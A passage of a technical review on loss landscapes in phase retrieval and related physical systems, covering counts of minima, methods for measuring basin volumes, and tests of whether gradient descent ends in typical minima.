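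The most numerous minima are marginal at every α that Maillard and colleagues examined. Their count of all stationary points suggests why. The most numerous stationary points have a small share of negative eigenvalues, so they are not minima. Among the points with no negative eigenvalues, the most numerous are then likely to be those whose spectrum starts at zero. Minima whose spectrum starts above zero may also exist in smaller numbers, but the calculation does not count them separately.

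If gradient descent ended in minima whose spectra stayed clearly above zero, those minima would be atypical. But a marginal spectrum would not be enough to show that the minima are typical, because rarer kinds of minima could also be marginal.

The prediction for the labels is the most distinctive. At a random point on the equator, y and y∗ are independent Gaussian numbers, so a plot of one against the other is a round cloud. At a typical minimum on the equator, the sizes of y and y∗ match closely, so the points cluster along the two diagonals y = y∗ and y = −y∗. The candidate fits most of the measurements well even though it is at right angles to the signal, because at q = 0 the calculation does not favour the correct signs over the wrong ones.

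At a = 1 and α = 3, the typical minimum on the equator has a loss of about 0.096, while the average loss over the equator is about 1.93, which is 20 times as high. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence that descent has found anything about the signal.

Across minima of all energies, the complexity is highest at the equator and falls steadily as q increases, so the most numerous minima contain no information about the signal. But at a = 1 and α = 3, Maillard and colleagues found that minima with half the typical energy are concentrated at a substantial overlap. A bias towards low energy could therefore also be a bias towards the signal, in which case even a modest difference in basin size would affect how much descent learns.

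### What mathematicians have proved

Asgari, Montanari and Saeed made the upper bound rigorous for a broad class of models, including ones where the data depend on several hidden directions. Their formula still requires a search over probability distributions, but Montanari and Saeed proved that for models with one hidden direction, this reduces to a search over a fixed number of parameters. Maillard and colleagues made the same kind of simplification without a full proof.

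However, the theorem does not cover the phase-retrieval loss, because it assumes that the curvature weights are bounded, and in phase retrieval they grow without limit as y increases. The theorem also leaves out the condition on the signal direction, so it would not by itself remove the saddles along the ridge.

Montanari and Saeed also give conditions under which the growth rate of the number of minima falls to zero, which they call "rate trivialisation". In this case, all minima, apart from some poorly behaved ones that the theorem excludes, have nearly the same label distribution and therefore the same training loss and distance from the signal. They expect, but do not prove, that only one minimum remains. Earlier general results of this type required the number of data points per parameter to grow with log d, whereas theirs requires only that it be a sufficiently large constant.

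When rate trivialisation holds, the labels have a simple description. Each output v comes from a Gaussian number u by minimising

(v − u)²/(2s) + ℓ(v),

where ℓ is the loss at that data point and the constant s sets how far the output can move from u to reduce it. The Hessian is stable if the average of [sF/(1 + sF)]² is less than 1/α. Maillard and colleagues use the same quantity to find the edge of the spectrum, and at their marginal minima it equals 1/α exactly.

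Montanari and Saeed work out the example of linear regression with the Tukey loss, the same model they used in their repeated runs of gradient descent. They prove that all minima look alike for this loss when α is large enough. In simulations, their predictions remain accurate at values of α well below what the proof requires. They estimate the true threshold with a heuristic argument, and the repeated runs are consistent with that estimate.

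Kent-Dobias instead rewrites the absolute determinant using extra variables, some of which anticommute (swapping two of them flips the sign of their product). He simplifies the problem using supersymmetry, a symmetry between the two sorts of variable. Five numbers then describe the stationary points. One of them is π times the density of Hessian eigenvalues at zero. Typical stationary points at a given energy are saddles with many descending directions if this density is positive. If it is zero, they are minima, although, as usual, they could be saddles with few descending directions. The threshold energy is the energy at which the density first becomes positive.

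This method computes complexities without proving them. Kent-Dobias applies it to several models, including nonlinear least squares and the perceptron, a model of a single artificial neuron. His results are annealed, like those for phase retrieval. The method extends naturally to quenched counts, but he leaves most of that for a later paper.

In one of his examples, a perceptron that tolerates some errors, the most numerous kind of stationary point can change abruptly. With two training patterns per parameter, stationary points are most numerous at zero energy. At 4.5 patterns per parameter, the complexity has a second, lower peak at a positive energy, and by 5.1 this peak is the higher one. Between those two values, a tiny increase in data moves the typical energy from zero to a clearly positive value, although both kinds of stationary point exist before and after the switch.

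## Measuring how basin size depends on energy

The Kac–Rice formula gives Σ(e), the complexity at each energy, but not v(e), the logarithm of the average basin volume per parameter. If a system has few minima, we can measure their basins by running descent from many random starts, because the share of runs that end in a minimum approximates its basin's share of the starting volume. Hagh, Liu and Nagel (2026), in *Basin-volume distributions in monodisperse particle packings and their role in memory formation*, packed 13 equal soft spheres into a box from ten million random starts and found only 33 different packings. But if a system has 10⁵⁰ minima with basins of roughly similar size, a billion runs will almost certainly never reach the same one twice. Every minimum found then has a count of one, so the counts can't be used to measure basin volumes.

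### The volume of a single basin

To measure such a basin, we can pick points around the minimum, run descent from each, and see which return to it. Picking the points evenly inside a ball works badly in high dimensions. Casiulis and Martiniani (2022) show why in *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes*, using a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 2. Its corners are at distance √d from the centre, and most of its volume is at a distance of about √(d/3), deep in the corners. A ball large enough to contain the cube therefore lies almost entirely outside it, while a small ball inside the cube misses most of the volume. With 100,000 points in 64 dimensions, the best estimate was wrong by about half, and real basins are much less regular than cubes.

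In *Direct determination of the size of basins of attraction of jammed solids*, Xu, Frenkel and Liu (2011) used thermodynamic integration, which physicists developed to calculate the free energy of crystals. They simulated a random walk tied to the minimum by a spring of stiffness k. After each proposed step, they ran descent from the new point and rejected the step if descent ended in a different minimum. A very stiff spring confines the walk to a tiny region whose volume we can calculate. With no spring, the walk covers the whole basin.

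To connect these two cases, let u be the distance from the minimum, and let Q(k) be the integral of exp(−ku²/2) over the basin. Q(0) is the basin's volume. As k increases, log Q falls at the rate ⟨u²⟩/2, where ⟨u²⟩ is the average squared distance during a walk with stiffness k. So, for a large stiffness K,

log(volume) = log Q(K) + ½ ∫ ⟨u²⟩ dk, with k running from 0 to K.

Simulations at several values of the stiffness K give ⟨u²⟩ at each value. If K is large enough, the walk rarely reaches the edge of the basin, so Q(K) is close to (2π/K)^(d/2).

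Suppose the basin is the stretch of a line from −1 to 1, and K = 25. Then Q(K) is 0.501, and its logarithm is −0.691. As the spring's stiffness increases from 0 to 25, ⟨u²⟩/2 falls from 0.167 to 0.020, and its integral over that range is 1.384. Adding the logarithm and the integral gives 0.693, which is the logarithm of the basin's correct length, 2. For a cube with sides of length 2 in 100 dimensions, both terms are 100 times larger, so the method gives a volume of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

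Xu and colleagues tested the method on packings of 8 to 16 soft disks, where up to 100 million random starts found nearly every minimum. The calculated basin volumes agreed with the share of runs that ended in each minimum. The method takes a lot of computation because every step of the walk requires a complete descent.

### Correcting for basin size

Runs from random starts reach each minimum with probability proportional to its basin volume, so they oversample minima with large basins. Suppose a landscape has 10 minima at energy 1, each with 5% of the starting volume, and 100 minima at energy 2, each with 0.5%. Half of all runs end at each energy, so the average final energy is 1.5, although the average over all minima is 1.91. The average basin size over runs is 2.75% of the volume, and dividing the total volume by this average would give about 36 minima instead of 110.

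To undo the bias, we weight each run by one over its basin's share of the volume. Runs that end in large basins get a weight of 20, and runs that end in small ones get 200. The average weight is 110, which is the number of minima, and the weighted average energy is 1.91. Equivalently, the number of minima is the total volume divided by the mean basin volume, if the mean counts every minimum once.

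Using this method, Xu and colleagues found that the logarithm of the number of packings of N disks follows 0.83N − 2.48, which gives a complexity of 0.83 per disk. Dividing the logarithm by N at 16 disks would have given only about 0.68, so the growth with N is a better guide to large systems than the value at one size.

The correction doesn't account for basins that no run finds. Suppose the example also had a million minima whose basins together fill a millionth of the volume. A thousand runs would almost certainly miss them all, and the estimate would still be 110. Researchers therefore fit a smooth curve to the basin sizes they have measured and extrapolate to smaller ones.

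This extrapolation can extend far beyond the sampled volumes. Suppose the logarithms of the sampled volumes follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Dividing by volume moves the centre of the curve down by σ², which is σ standard deviations. If σ is 5, the most common minima lie five standard deviations below the centre of the sample, and a few hundred measurements would include none of them. The estimated number of minima and their most common energy then depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

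### Liquids and binary strings

Massen and Doye, in *Power-law distributions for the areas of the basins of attraction*, measured average basin sizes without measuring individual basins. They simulated three supercooled liquids with 256 atoms each: a mixture of two kinds of atom, a one-component glass-former and silicon. They estimated the number of minima at each energy from ordinary simulations at fixed temperature, with regular descents to the nearest minimum. They then ran a random walk on a staircase version of the landscape, in which every point has the energy of the minimum that descent reaches from it. The time the walk spends at an energy is proportional to the product of the number of minima there, their average basin size and a known temperature factor, so dividing that time by the number of minima and the temperature factor gives the average basin size.

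In all three liquids, basin size fell roughly exponentially as the energy rose, so v(e), in the notation of the simple model, is close to a downward-sloping straight line. The sampled basins differed in size by factors of 10¹³ to 10¹⁸, which is a difference of only 0.04 to 0.05 in log volume for each of the 768 coordinates. The calculation assumes that basin size depends only on energy, so it shows the average trend but not how much basins at the same energy differ in size.

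In *Landscape statistics of the low autocorrelated binary string problem*, Ferreira, Fontanari and Stadler could assign every string of 20 binary digits to its basin because there are only about a million of them. The problem, which has applications in radar, is to find strings that resemble shifted copies of themselves as little as possible. From each string, descent flips whichever digit lowers the energy most and stops when no flip lowers it. They compared this landscape with several random ones, including a spin glass in which spins interact in groups of four.

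The logarithm of basin size was roughly linear in energy in every landscape except the random energy model, and the lowest minima had the largest basins. In the random energy model, each string has an independent random energy, and all the low-energy minima have basins of about the same size. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the difference to correlations in the other landscapes, where neighbouring strings have similar energies, so the strings around a deep minimum tend to have low energies too.

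The loss in phase retrieval also changes smoothly from one candidate to the next, so it is more like the correlated landscapes. In the four-spin glass, as in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, basins differ in size even though the interactions are long-range, with every spin interacting with all the others.

### Packings of disks and spheres

In *Numerical test of the Edwards conjecture*, Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016) used basin volumes to test directly whether all packings are equally likely. They packed 64 disks with hard cores and soft shells at eight densities, with disks covering 82.8% to 86% of the area, and measured 365 to 770 basins at each density.

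Their test compares the logarithm of the number of packings with the average, over runs, of −log p, where p is the probability of the packing that the run reached. The two are equal if all packings are equally likely; otherwise the average is lower. In the example with 110 minima, they are 4.70 and 4.15. In the disk packings, the gap narrowed as the density fell and extrapolated to zero at a density of about 0.82, where the disks are about to lose contact and the packing stops being rigid. At higher densities, packings under more pressure had smaller basins.

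A separate extrapolation of how strongly basin size depends on pressure also reached zero at a density of 0.82, but with an uncertainty of 0.07, about twice the width of the range of densities studied. Martiniani and colleagues estimated that, for infinitely many disks, basins become equal in size at a density of 0.841. They based this estimate on pressure fluctuations in systems of up to 128 disks, because measuring enough basins in larger systems took too much computation.

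Even if basins are exactly equal in size at that point, this gives little support to the working hypothesis elsewhere, because the average pressure and the energy that the disks store by pressing into each other both fall to zero there. Equal basins in that limit don't show that basin size is unrelated to energy in a landscape whose minima span a band of energies. More encouragingly, the researchers also found that at every density they studied, packings with the same pressure had similar basin volumes. This is roughly the fixed-energy version of the Edwards hypothesis, and it suggests that most of the variation in basin volume among these packings is associated with pressure.

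Hagh and colleagues found much more scatter in packings of 67 equal spheres. They ran more than two billion descents and reached over ten million packings more than once. The basins of those packings fill more than 98% of the starting volume. Descents could reach the same packing again because the spheres are identical, so swapping two of them leaves the packing unchanged. With distinguishable spheres, each basin would split into more than 10⁹⁴ copies.

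The volume of each basin was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, with the largest ranked first. The 90 basins ranked 11th to 100th therefore had about as much combined volume as the nine million ranked between one million and ten million. Lower-energy packings tended to have larger basins, but only slightly, and basins of similar size had very different energies. The packing with the third-lowest energy turned up only once in two billion runs.

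Basin size was hard to predict from the landscape near the minimum, as in the ring of oscillators. Hagh and colleagues moved out from each minimum along every eigenvector of the Hessian until descent led to a different minimum, then multiplied the widths to get the volume of a box. For 89 spheres, the ratio of the basin's true volume to the box's volume varied by more than 160 orders of magnitude, even among basins of nearly equal size. In *Calculations of the Structure of Basin Volumes for Mechanically Stable Packings* (2011), Ashwin, Blawzdziewicz and colleagues also found that the probability of a packing depends on parts of its basin far from the minimum, and that the relevant distance grows with system size.

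### How the choice of algorithm changes the basins

The usual definition of a basin assumes steepest descent with infinitely small steps. This is slow to compute, so most researchers use faster algorithms. FIRE adds momentum, and L-BFGS uses earlier gradients to estimate the curvature and choose better steps. Either can reach a different minimum than steepest descent does from the same starting point.

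Asenjo, Stevenson and colleagues (2013), in *Visualizing Basins of Attraction for Different Minimization Algorithms*, measured how often other minimizers reach a different minimum from steepest descent when started at the same point. They used a cluster of three atoms with four minima and about 170,000 starting points. FIRE reached a different minimum from 4% to 11% of the starting points, depending on the maximum step size. L-BFGS did so from 6% to 17%, and two other standard methods from about 23%.

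The errors are far worse in larger systems. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, compared the same algorithms with a solver that follows the descent equation very accurately. Beyond about 64 disks, FIRE and L-BFGS almost never reached the correct minimum. Gradient descent with an adaptive step size, using a setting from earlier work, failed beyond about 128 disks. The faster algorithms also made the basins look fragmented, with jagged edges that were smooth when computed with the accurate solver.

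Averages over many runs were more reliable. FIRE and L-BFGS reached slightly lower energies than steepest descent, but the relative error shrank roughly as N^(−1/6), so it should disappear in an infinite system, although a thousandfold increase in N reduces it only about threefold. The errors in basin volume instead grew with N. FIRE overestimated the volumes of the basins that Suryadevara and colleagues measured, probably because momentum carries some runs over ridges. The measured basins were mostly large, so small ones must lose volume to them.

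Martiniani and colleagues used FIRE to test the Edwards hypothesis. Suryadevara and colleagues, who include Martiniani, list that study among those whose scope is now in question. Hagh and colleagues also used FIRE, but compared it with steepest descent for 13 and 67 spheres. Individual runs could end in different packings, but the distributions of basin sizes agreed within counting error. This agreement supports their ranking of basin sizes, though it doesn't directly check how size depends on energy.

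The two groups also disagree about the shape of the distribution. Suryadevara and colleagues argue that basin sizes are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that earlier reports of power laws came from seeing only the upper tail of this distribution. Hagh and colleagues accept that a log-normal curve fits their data about as well as a power law, but argue that the large basins matter most for the behaviour of the material because nearly all runs end in them. The small basins also matter for the working hypothesis, because the most numerous minima may be among those that random starts hardly ever find.

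Changing the algorithm doesn't move the minima, so Σ(e) stays the same, but v(e) can change. Even if plain gradient descent ends in typical minima on some loss, a version with momentum or large steps might not.

### Counting starting points backwards

For some systems, we can calculate how many starting points lead to each energy without sampling. Behrens, Hudcová and Zdeborová (2023), in *Backtracking Dynamical Cavity Method*, studied spins on a large random network in which each spin has four neighbours. The energy is lowest when neighbours disagree. At each step, all spins update at once. Each takes the state opposite to most of its neighbours, or keeps its current state if they are evenly split. At a fixed point, no single flip would lower the energy, so we can treat it as a minimum.

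The method works backwards from these endpoints by counting all sequences of p steps that lead to a fixed point. Since the rule has no randomness, each starting point produces exactly one sequence, so this is also the number of starting points that reach a fixed point within p steps. Behrens and colleagues treat the whole history of a spin as one variable with 2^(p+1) possible values. A set of histories is allowed if neighbouring spins follow the update rule at every step and the final state is a fixed point. A large random network looks like a tree around almost every spin, so they can count the allowed sets by passing tables of numbers between neighbours until the tables stop changing. They add a weight on the final energy to separate the count by energy.

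In the table of results below, energy is scaled so that −1 would mean all neighbours disagree. The middle column gives the logarithm of the number of starting points counted, as a percentage of the logarithm of the total number of starting points.

| Steps back, p | Share of the total logarithm | Energy where most of the counted starts end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.3% | −0.362 |
| 1 | 86.8% | −0.476 |
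| 2 | 95.2% | −0.516 |
| 4 | 99.3% | −0.541 |
| 7 | 99.95% | −0.547 |

When p = 0, the only starting points are the fixed points, so the top row describes the most numerous minima. If the working hypothesis held, the dynamics would end at an energy of −0.362. In simulations with 100,000 spins, they ended at −0.5475, about 50% lower. The backward count was already very close to this value by p = 7.

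The 99.95% is a share of a logarithm, so it overstates how complete the count is. With 100,000 spins, the count covers only about one starting point in 10¹⁵, because most runs take more than seven steps. The count still appears to have nearly converged, because the energy barely changes over the last few values of p and agrees with the simulations.

*Dynamical Cavity Method for Hypergraphs and its Application to Quenches* (2024) extends the method to problems in which each constraint can link more than two variables. *Minority Takeover in Majority Dynamics* (2025) uses it to search for rare starting points that lead to unusual outcomes. But the method still needs discrete variables that update simultaneously and have few neighbours each, while phase retrieval has continuous parameters that all interact. Behrens and colleagues say that dense, continuous problems would require a backward version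 of dynamical mean-field theory, which describes the motion of very large systems through a few averaged quantities.

### From small systems to large d

Most of these measurements come from systems with at most a few hundred coordinates, whereas the working hypothesis is about very large d. Small systems can still be useful because a basin's log volume and total energy both grow in proportion to d, so the slope of log volume plotted against total energy is v′(e) at any size. If the plot for 20 spins is a straight line, its slope is a reasonable first estimate for 20,000 spins, provided that larger systems of the same kind follow the same trend. The estimate must also come from energies near the peak of the complexity, which random starts may rarely reach.

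A weak correlation between energy and basin size, like the one Hagh and colleagues found, can still lead descent to rare minima. Suppose the energy per parameter varies among minima with standard deviation 0.1/√d, the log volume per parameter varies with standard deviation 0.5/√d, and the correlation between them is only −0.2. On a scatter plot, basin size would look almost unrelated to energy. If both quantities follow bell curves, descent ends at an energy per parameter 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01 below that of the most numerous minima, for any d. Minima at that lower energy are 13 times rarer than the most numerous ones when d = 512, and about 5 × 10²¹ times rarer when d = 10,000. Repeated visits also favour large basins, and leaving out the small ones can make a correlation look weaker than it is among all minima.

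The scatter in basin size also matters. In this example, descent reaches minima with unusually large basins. At d = 512, minima with basins that large are about 10²⁸ times rarer than minima with the most common basin size. Descent therefore samples minima extremely unevenly, even though the energy is almost right. If large basins in phase retrieval tend to belong to minima with less curvature towards the signal, descent could start to succeed at a lower sample ratio than one would predict from typical minima.

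Repeated descents could measure basin sizes in phase retrieval directly if d were small enough for runs to reach the same minima many times. But at d = 30, a random start has an overlap of about 0.18 with the signal, so many runs would begin well away from the equator. The measured slope could therefore be quite different from the slope at large d.

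## Comparing the minima gradient descent reaches with predicted typical minima

Maillard and colleagues tested the working hypothesis in phase retrieval without measuring any basins. They ran gradient descent many times at d = 512, kept the runs that failed to find the signal, and compared their endpoints with the typical minima that the Kac–Rice formula predicts. If differences in basin size strongly biased descent toward rarer minima, the two should not match.

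### The protocol

Every run uses new data and a new starting point, which has a chosen overlap q₀ with the signal and random components in all other directions. The run then has two phases.

In the first phase, the program keeps the overlap fixed at q₀. After each ordinary gradient step on all the data, it removes the component of θ along the signal, rescales the remainder to length √(1 − q₀²), and adds q₀θ∗. In the second phase, descent continues without the constraint. The predictions hold on the unit sphere, so anyone repeating the experiment should also rescale θ to length 1 after each free step. The printed update rule omits this rescaling.

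| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Dimension d | 512 |
| Constant a in the loss | 0.01, with further runs at 1 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Steps with the overlap pinned | 60,000 |
| Free steps | up to 108,000, which is 12,000 log₂ d |
| Runs for each choice of α and q₀ | 1,000 to 2,400 |
| Definition of success | final overlap above 0.99 in magnitude |
| Runs compared with the prediction for q | failures with a final overlap within 0.05 of q |

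Maillard and colleagues checked that the learning rate was small enough by lowering it until the success rate stopped changing.

Pinning is necessary because a random start at d = 512 overlaps slightly with the signal, and free descent can amplify that overlap before getting trapped. In infinite dimension there would be no overlap to amplify. Bonnaire and colleagues followed one free run at d = 2,048 and α = 3.1, and its overlap had reached about 0.4 in magnitude by the time its loss levelled off. A prediction for q = 0 doesn't apply to such a run, so they introduced pinning at zero overlap. Maillard and colleagues extended it to other values.

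### Energies, spectra and labels

The first comparison covers energies at q = 0, 0.1 and 0.2 over a range of α. The mean energy of the trapped runs was always inside the predicted band, close to the energy of the most numerous minima. Maillard and colleagues take this as evidence that these runs do not end in "exotic, low-probability minima".

The other comparisons were at q = 0, for α = 3.5 and 4.5. The predicted Hessian spectrum closely matched the simulated eigenvalues in both the middle and the tails of the distribution. The curvature weights also matched, apart from a small discrepancy at zero, where the predicted density has a singularity that the simulated sample doesn't resolve.

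The density of the weights, (12y² − 4y∗²)/(a + y∗²), goes to infinity at zero, though only logarithmically, because the weight has a saddle point at y = y∗ = 0. The weight is zero there, rises as y moves away from zero, and falls as y∗ moves away from zero. A histogram rounds off the spike because its bins have finite width. The discrepancy should have little effect on the spectrum, because data points with weights near zero contribute almost nothing to the Hessian.

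The last comparison is between label distributions, which Maillard and colleagues call visually indistinguishable. For typical minima on the equator, and α below about 7, their predicted density simplifies to the Gaussian exp[−(y² + y∗²)/2] multiplied by

(α + gF) · exp[ −ℓ′²/(2αA) − (g + λ)yℓ′/α + λF/(α + gF) ]

and a normalising constant. As before, ℓ′ is the slope of the loss at a data point, F is the curvature weight and A is the average of ℓ′². The number g solves the Marchenko–Pastur equation at zero curvature, and λ takes the value at which the lower edge of the spectrum just touches zero. All three numbers follow from α and a, so the prediction has no parameters that one could adjust to fit the simulations.

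The simulated labels form the sharp, non-Gaussian pattern that the formula predicts. Without this extra factor, they would form the round Gaussian cloud of a random point. Matching the pattern is a much more demanding test than matching the energy, because the prediction covers a whole surface rather than a single number.

However, the four comparisons are not independent evidence, because the label distribution determines the energy and the curvature weights. It also determines the spectrum if the remaining coordinates of the data behave like random noise. So if the label distributions match, the other three quantities should match too.

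Comparing the labels with a Gaussian also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Any point with a low loss has |y| close to |y∗| for most of the data, so its labels lie near the two diagonals whether or not it is a typical minimum. Evidence that the minima are typical has to come from finer details, such as how far the labels spread around the diagonals and how that spread changes with y∗.

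Maillard and colleagues repeated all the comparisons at a = 1 and again found close agreement.

### How different the alternatives are

A match is informative only if other kinds of minima would not have matched. Maillard and colleagues plot the predicted energies of the lowest, typical and highest minima, so the energy comparison can distinguish typical minima from the other two. They also plot the Hessian spectra of all three at α = 6. But they do not plot the label distributions of the lowest and highest minima, so it is unclear how much the match in labels rules out.

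The complexity gives a rough idea of how different those distributions are. In the formula for Σ, replacing the best label distribution with another lowers the complexity by about α times the relative entropy between the two. At α = 6.5, the complexity is about 0.007 for typical minima and zero at both ends of the band, so the relative entropy between the typical minima and those at either end is about 0.007/6.5, or 0.001. By Pinsker's inequality, which uses relative entropy to limit how much two distributions can differ, moving about 2% of the data points would be enough to turn one distribution into the other. The estimate is rough because other terms in the formula also change, but a difference this small would be very hard to see on a plot.

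The band is wider at α = 3.5 and 4.5, so the distributions there should differ more. Without plots or numbers for the alternatives, we can't tell whether the simulated labels would also have seemed to match the prediction for the lowest minima.

The simulations may already contain enough data to distinguish the two distributions. At α = 6.5, each run has 3,328 pairs of labels. If the pairs were independent, one run would on average favour the correct distribution over the wrong one by a factor of about 36, and combining ten runs would make the evidence overwhelming. The prediction's accuracy is a bigger obstacle than the amount of data, because the formula is for infinite d and its errors at d = 512 could easily affect 2% of the labels.

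Gradient descent could also be reaching atypical minima even when the energies agree closely, because a discrepancy too small to matter at d = 512 could correspond to very rare minima in a larger problem.

The spectra are most useful for ruling out minima that are clearly stable, with all their eigenvalues well above zero. If descent favoured such minima, the simulated spectra would have a gap above zero. A very small gap could go unnoticed, because the lowest eigenvalues in such a spectrum typically fluctuate by about d^(−2/3) of its overall scale, or 1.6% at d = 512.

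A predicted spectrum also leaves out isolated eigenvalues. *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (2026) compares predicted spectra with those from gradient descent simulations of a two-layer network with 2,000 parameters and 20 hidden units. In some simulations, a few eigenvalues separate from the rest. The predicted curve omits them because their share of the total vanishes as the network grows. In phase retrieval, the spectra could likewise match even if some of the failed runs had stopped at saddles.

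The comparison at α = 4.5 with a = 0.01 uses a ratio just above the point where even the lowest minima become unstable, so in very high dimension descent should not stay trapped. The failed runs at d = 512 may have ended in minima that exist only because d is finite, or they may have run out of steps near a saddle. During the free phase, a displacement along a direction with curvature −0.1 grows by a factor of only exp(108,000 × 0.0002 × 0.1), or about 9, so a run that begins to leave such a saddle could still be close to it when the phase ends.

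The comparison at α = 3.5 is therefore better evidence about traps. So are both comparisons at a = 1, where Maillard and colleagues predict that typical minima remain stable up to α ≈ 5.94.

### What pinning and discarding runs could hide

While the overlap is pinned, a run can get stuck at a saddle whose only descent direction points towards the signal, just as it can at a minimum. Once the overlap is released, the run can escape the saddle and find the signal, in which case the comparison excludes that run. At a = 0.01, the highest part of the band is the first to become unstable in this way, at α ≈ 2.76.

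At α = 3.5, none of the failed runs had very high energies. This could be because descent rarely reaches the highest points, or because it reaches them and escapes after release. Comparing energies at the moment of release, before any run can escape, would distinguish these explanations, as would comparing energies below α = 2.76, where the whole band is stable.

The final filter removes more runs. Maillard and colleagues report that, when α is large enough, failed runs that start with a positive overlap tend to end closer to the signal than they began, so the runs that stay within 0.05 of a chosen q might not be representative of all failures. Reporting the share of runs that each filter removes would show how serious the problem is.

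Pinning also changes the search. Bonnaire and colleagues note that the end of the pinned phase is not strictly a stationary point, because a small gradient towards the signal remains. They checked that the points they reached had the expected marginal Hessian, and in the 2026 experiment the free phase lets the runs settle further. But a modified procedure still determines which basins the runs reach. The argument for pinning is that it should make no difference in the limit of infinite d, so the results are evidence about that limit rather than about ordinary runs at d = 512, which often drift away from the equator.

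### Errors in the prediction itself

The Kac–Rice count is an average over data sets, so rare data sets could distort it. The simulations use ordinary data sets, and their close match with the prediction suggests that this distortion is small at these values of α. But the comparison tests the assumption that the averaged count describes ordinary data sets together with the assumption that gradient descent ends in typical minima.

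The plots would still agree if the typical minima of an ordinary data set had slightly lower energy than the formula predicts and gradient descent stopped slightly above them, because the two differences could cancel. Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli (2019), in *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*, also give a method, not fully rigorous, for finding the number of stationary points for a typical data set. Applying it to phase retrieval would help separate the two differences.

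A numerical check at a = 1 shows weaker agreement than the plots do. The ratio α at which the Hessian develops a downward direction towards the signal depends only on the label distribution. Bonnaire and colleagues calculated a ratio of 6.55 from the labels in their pinned simulations, while the predicted labels of typical minima give 5.94. Distributions that look the same when plotted can therefore lead to noticeably different thresholds.

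The simulated value is an uncertain benchmark, because Bonnaire and colleagues couldn't fully reconcile it with their own runs, which began to succeed near 5.5 after release. We can't tell from the plots whether the gap of about 10% comes from the finite dimension, errors in the averaged count, or a real difference between the minima that gradient descent reaches and typical ones.

### Why a simpler replica theory fits less well

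Physicists often predict the properties of minima with the replica method, which considers several copies of the system on the same data and then extrapolates to zero copies. *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) identifies the extrapolation from whole to fractional numbers of copies as the critical unjustified step.

The method also requires an assumption about how similar the copies are to each other. In one step of replica symmetry breaking, the copies fall into groups, and two copies have one overlap if they are in the same group and another if they are in different groups. More steps add groups within groups.

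*Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* used the one-step version for a phase-retrieval loss without the denominator. The predicted energies were close, but not equal, to those from 1,000 simulations at d = 2,048. The first four moments of the predicted label distribution also agreed well with the simulations, though they leave much of the distribution's shape untested. For the loss with the denominator, Maillard and colleagues report that the one-step theory is less accurate than the Kac–Rice prediction, even qualitatively, for both the label distribution and the Hessian spectrum. They leave the explanation to a longer version of their paper.

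One possible reason is that a single level of grouping is too simple, and both earlier papers say more levels should improve the results. Another, suggested by the formulas, is that the one-step theory describes marginal minima that are not the most numerous. In that theory, one number controls how strongly the calculation favours low loss, and *Complex Dynamics* adjusts that number until the spectrum just reaches zero. The Kac–Rice formula has a separate factor that depends on the curvature weights, so it can describe marginal minima without favouring low loss.

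The threshold at a = 1 complicates this comparison. Bonnaire and colleagues calculate it as 6.9 from the one-step label distribution, which is closer to their simulated value of 6.55 than the Kac–Rice prediction of 5.94 is. A theory can predict one quantity calculated from a distribution more accurately even if it gets the distribution's overall shape wrong.

The poor fit of the one-step theory shows that the visual comparison can reject some wrong predictions. But that theory's prediction came from a flawed calculation, and rejecting it doesn't show whether the comparison would detect real but atypical minima.

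### A sharper test

A more precise comparison would measure the distance between the simulated and predicted label distributions, for example as the largest difference in probability over a fixed set of regions in the plane. To interpret that distance, we would also need the distances from the typical prediction to the predictions for the lowest and highest minima. If the simulated labels were much closer to the typical prediction than to either of the other two, that would be strong evidence that gradient descent settles in typical minima. We should analyze runs separately as well as together, because pooling two different groups of minima could produce an average that looks typical.

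The experiment should also use several values of d, to see whether the remaining differences shrink towards zero. Raising d from 512 to 16,384 at the same α would require about 1,000 times as much computation per gradient step, but it would reduce the fluctuations at the edge of the spectrum from 1.6% to about 0.16%. *Complex Dynamics* includes runs of this size for its simpler loss.

That paper also avoids pinning by shuffling the labels, so that each measurement belongs to the wrong data vector. There is then no signal to find, and descent can run freely without drifting towards one. For α below about 7, the Kac–Rice prediction for shuffled labels should be the same as for the equator with a signal, because y and y∗ are independent at a random point in both cases and the extra condition on the signal direction has no effect. Running both versions on the same loss would show whether pinning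 or the choice of failed runs had changed the results.

Finally, the test needs a control set of minima known to be atypical. Simulated annealing might find them, because it adds random noise to the steps, slowly reduces it, and often reaches lower energies than direct descent. If the resulting minima were well below the typical energy, the count would show that they are rare, and the Kac–Rice formula would predict their labels and spectra at that energy. The test should then reject the typical prediction for these minima. If it did not, a match between that prediction and the minima from ordinary descent would be little evidence that those minima are typical.

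A harder control would use minima that have the typical energy but a gap in their spectrum, because comparing energies could not distinguish them from typical minima. Maillard and colleagues plan a calculation that includes these rarer minima.

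## The point where gradient descent starts to succeed, used as a test

More data can turn a minimum that traps gradient descent into a saddle with a descent direction towards the signal. Minima of different energies become saddles at different sample ratios α, so the ratio at which gradient descent starts to succeed is evidence about which minima trapped it. Measuring that ratio only requires counting successful runs.

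### How a minimum opens towards the signal

The change is an example of the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition, which three mathematicians described in 2005. Consider a large random matrix whose eigenvalues form a semicircle from 0 to 4, like the Hessian of a marginal minimum. Now reduce the curvature along one direction v by an amount s. While s is below 1, the lowest eigenvalue stays at 0 and its eigenvector has almost no component along v, because the random part of the matrix hides the change. When s exceeds 1, one eigenvalue leaves the rest of the spectrum (the bulk) and moves to

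2 − s − 1/s.

This is negative, so the minimum has become a saddle. The descending direction points partly along v, and the squared cosine of the angle between that direction and v is 1 − 1/s². At s = 1.5, the eigenvalue is −0.17 and the angle is about 42 degrees.

The curvature along v is 2 − s, which is +0.5 at s = 1.5. Moving straight along v therefore raises the loss, but moving at 42 degrees to v lowers it. The extra condition on the signal direction in the Kac–Rice count misses saddles of this kind.

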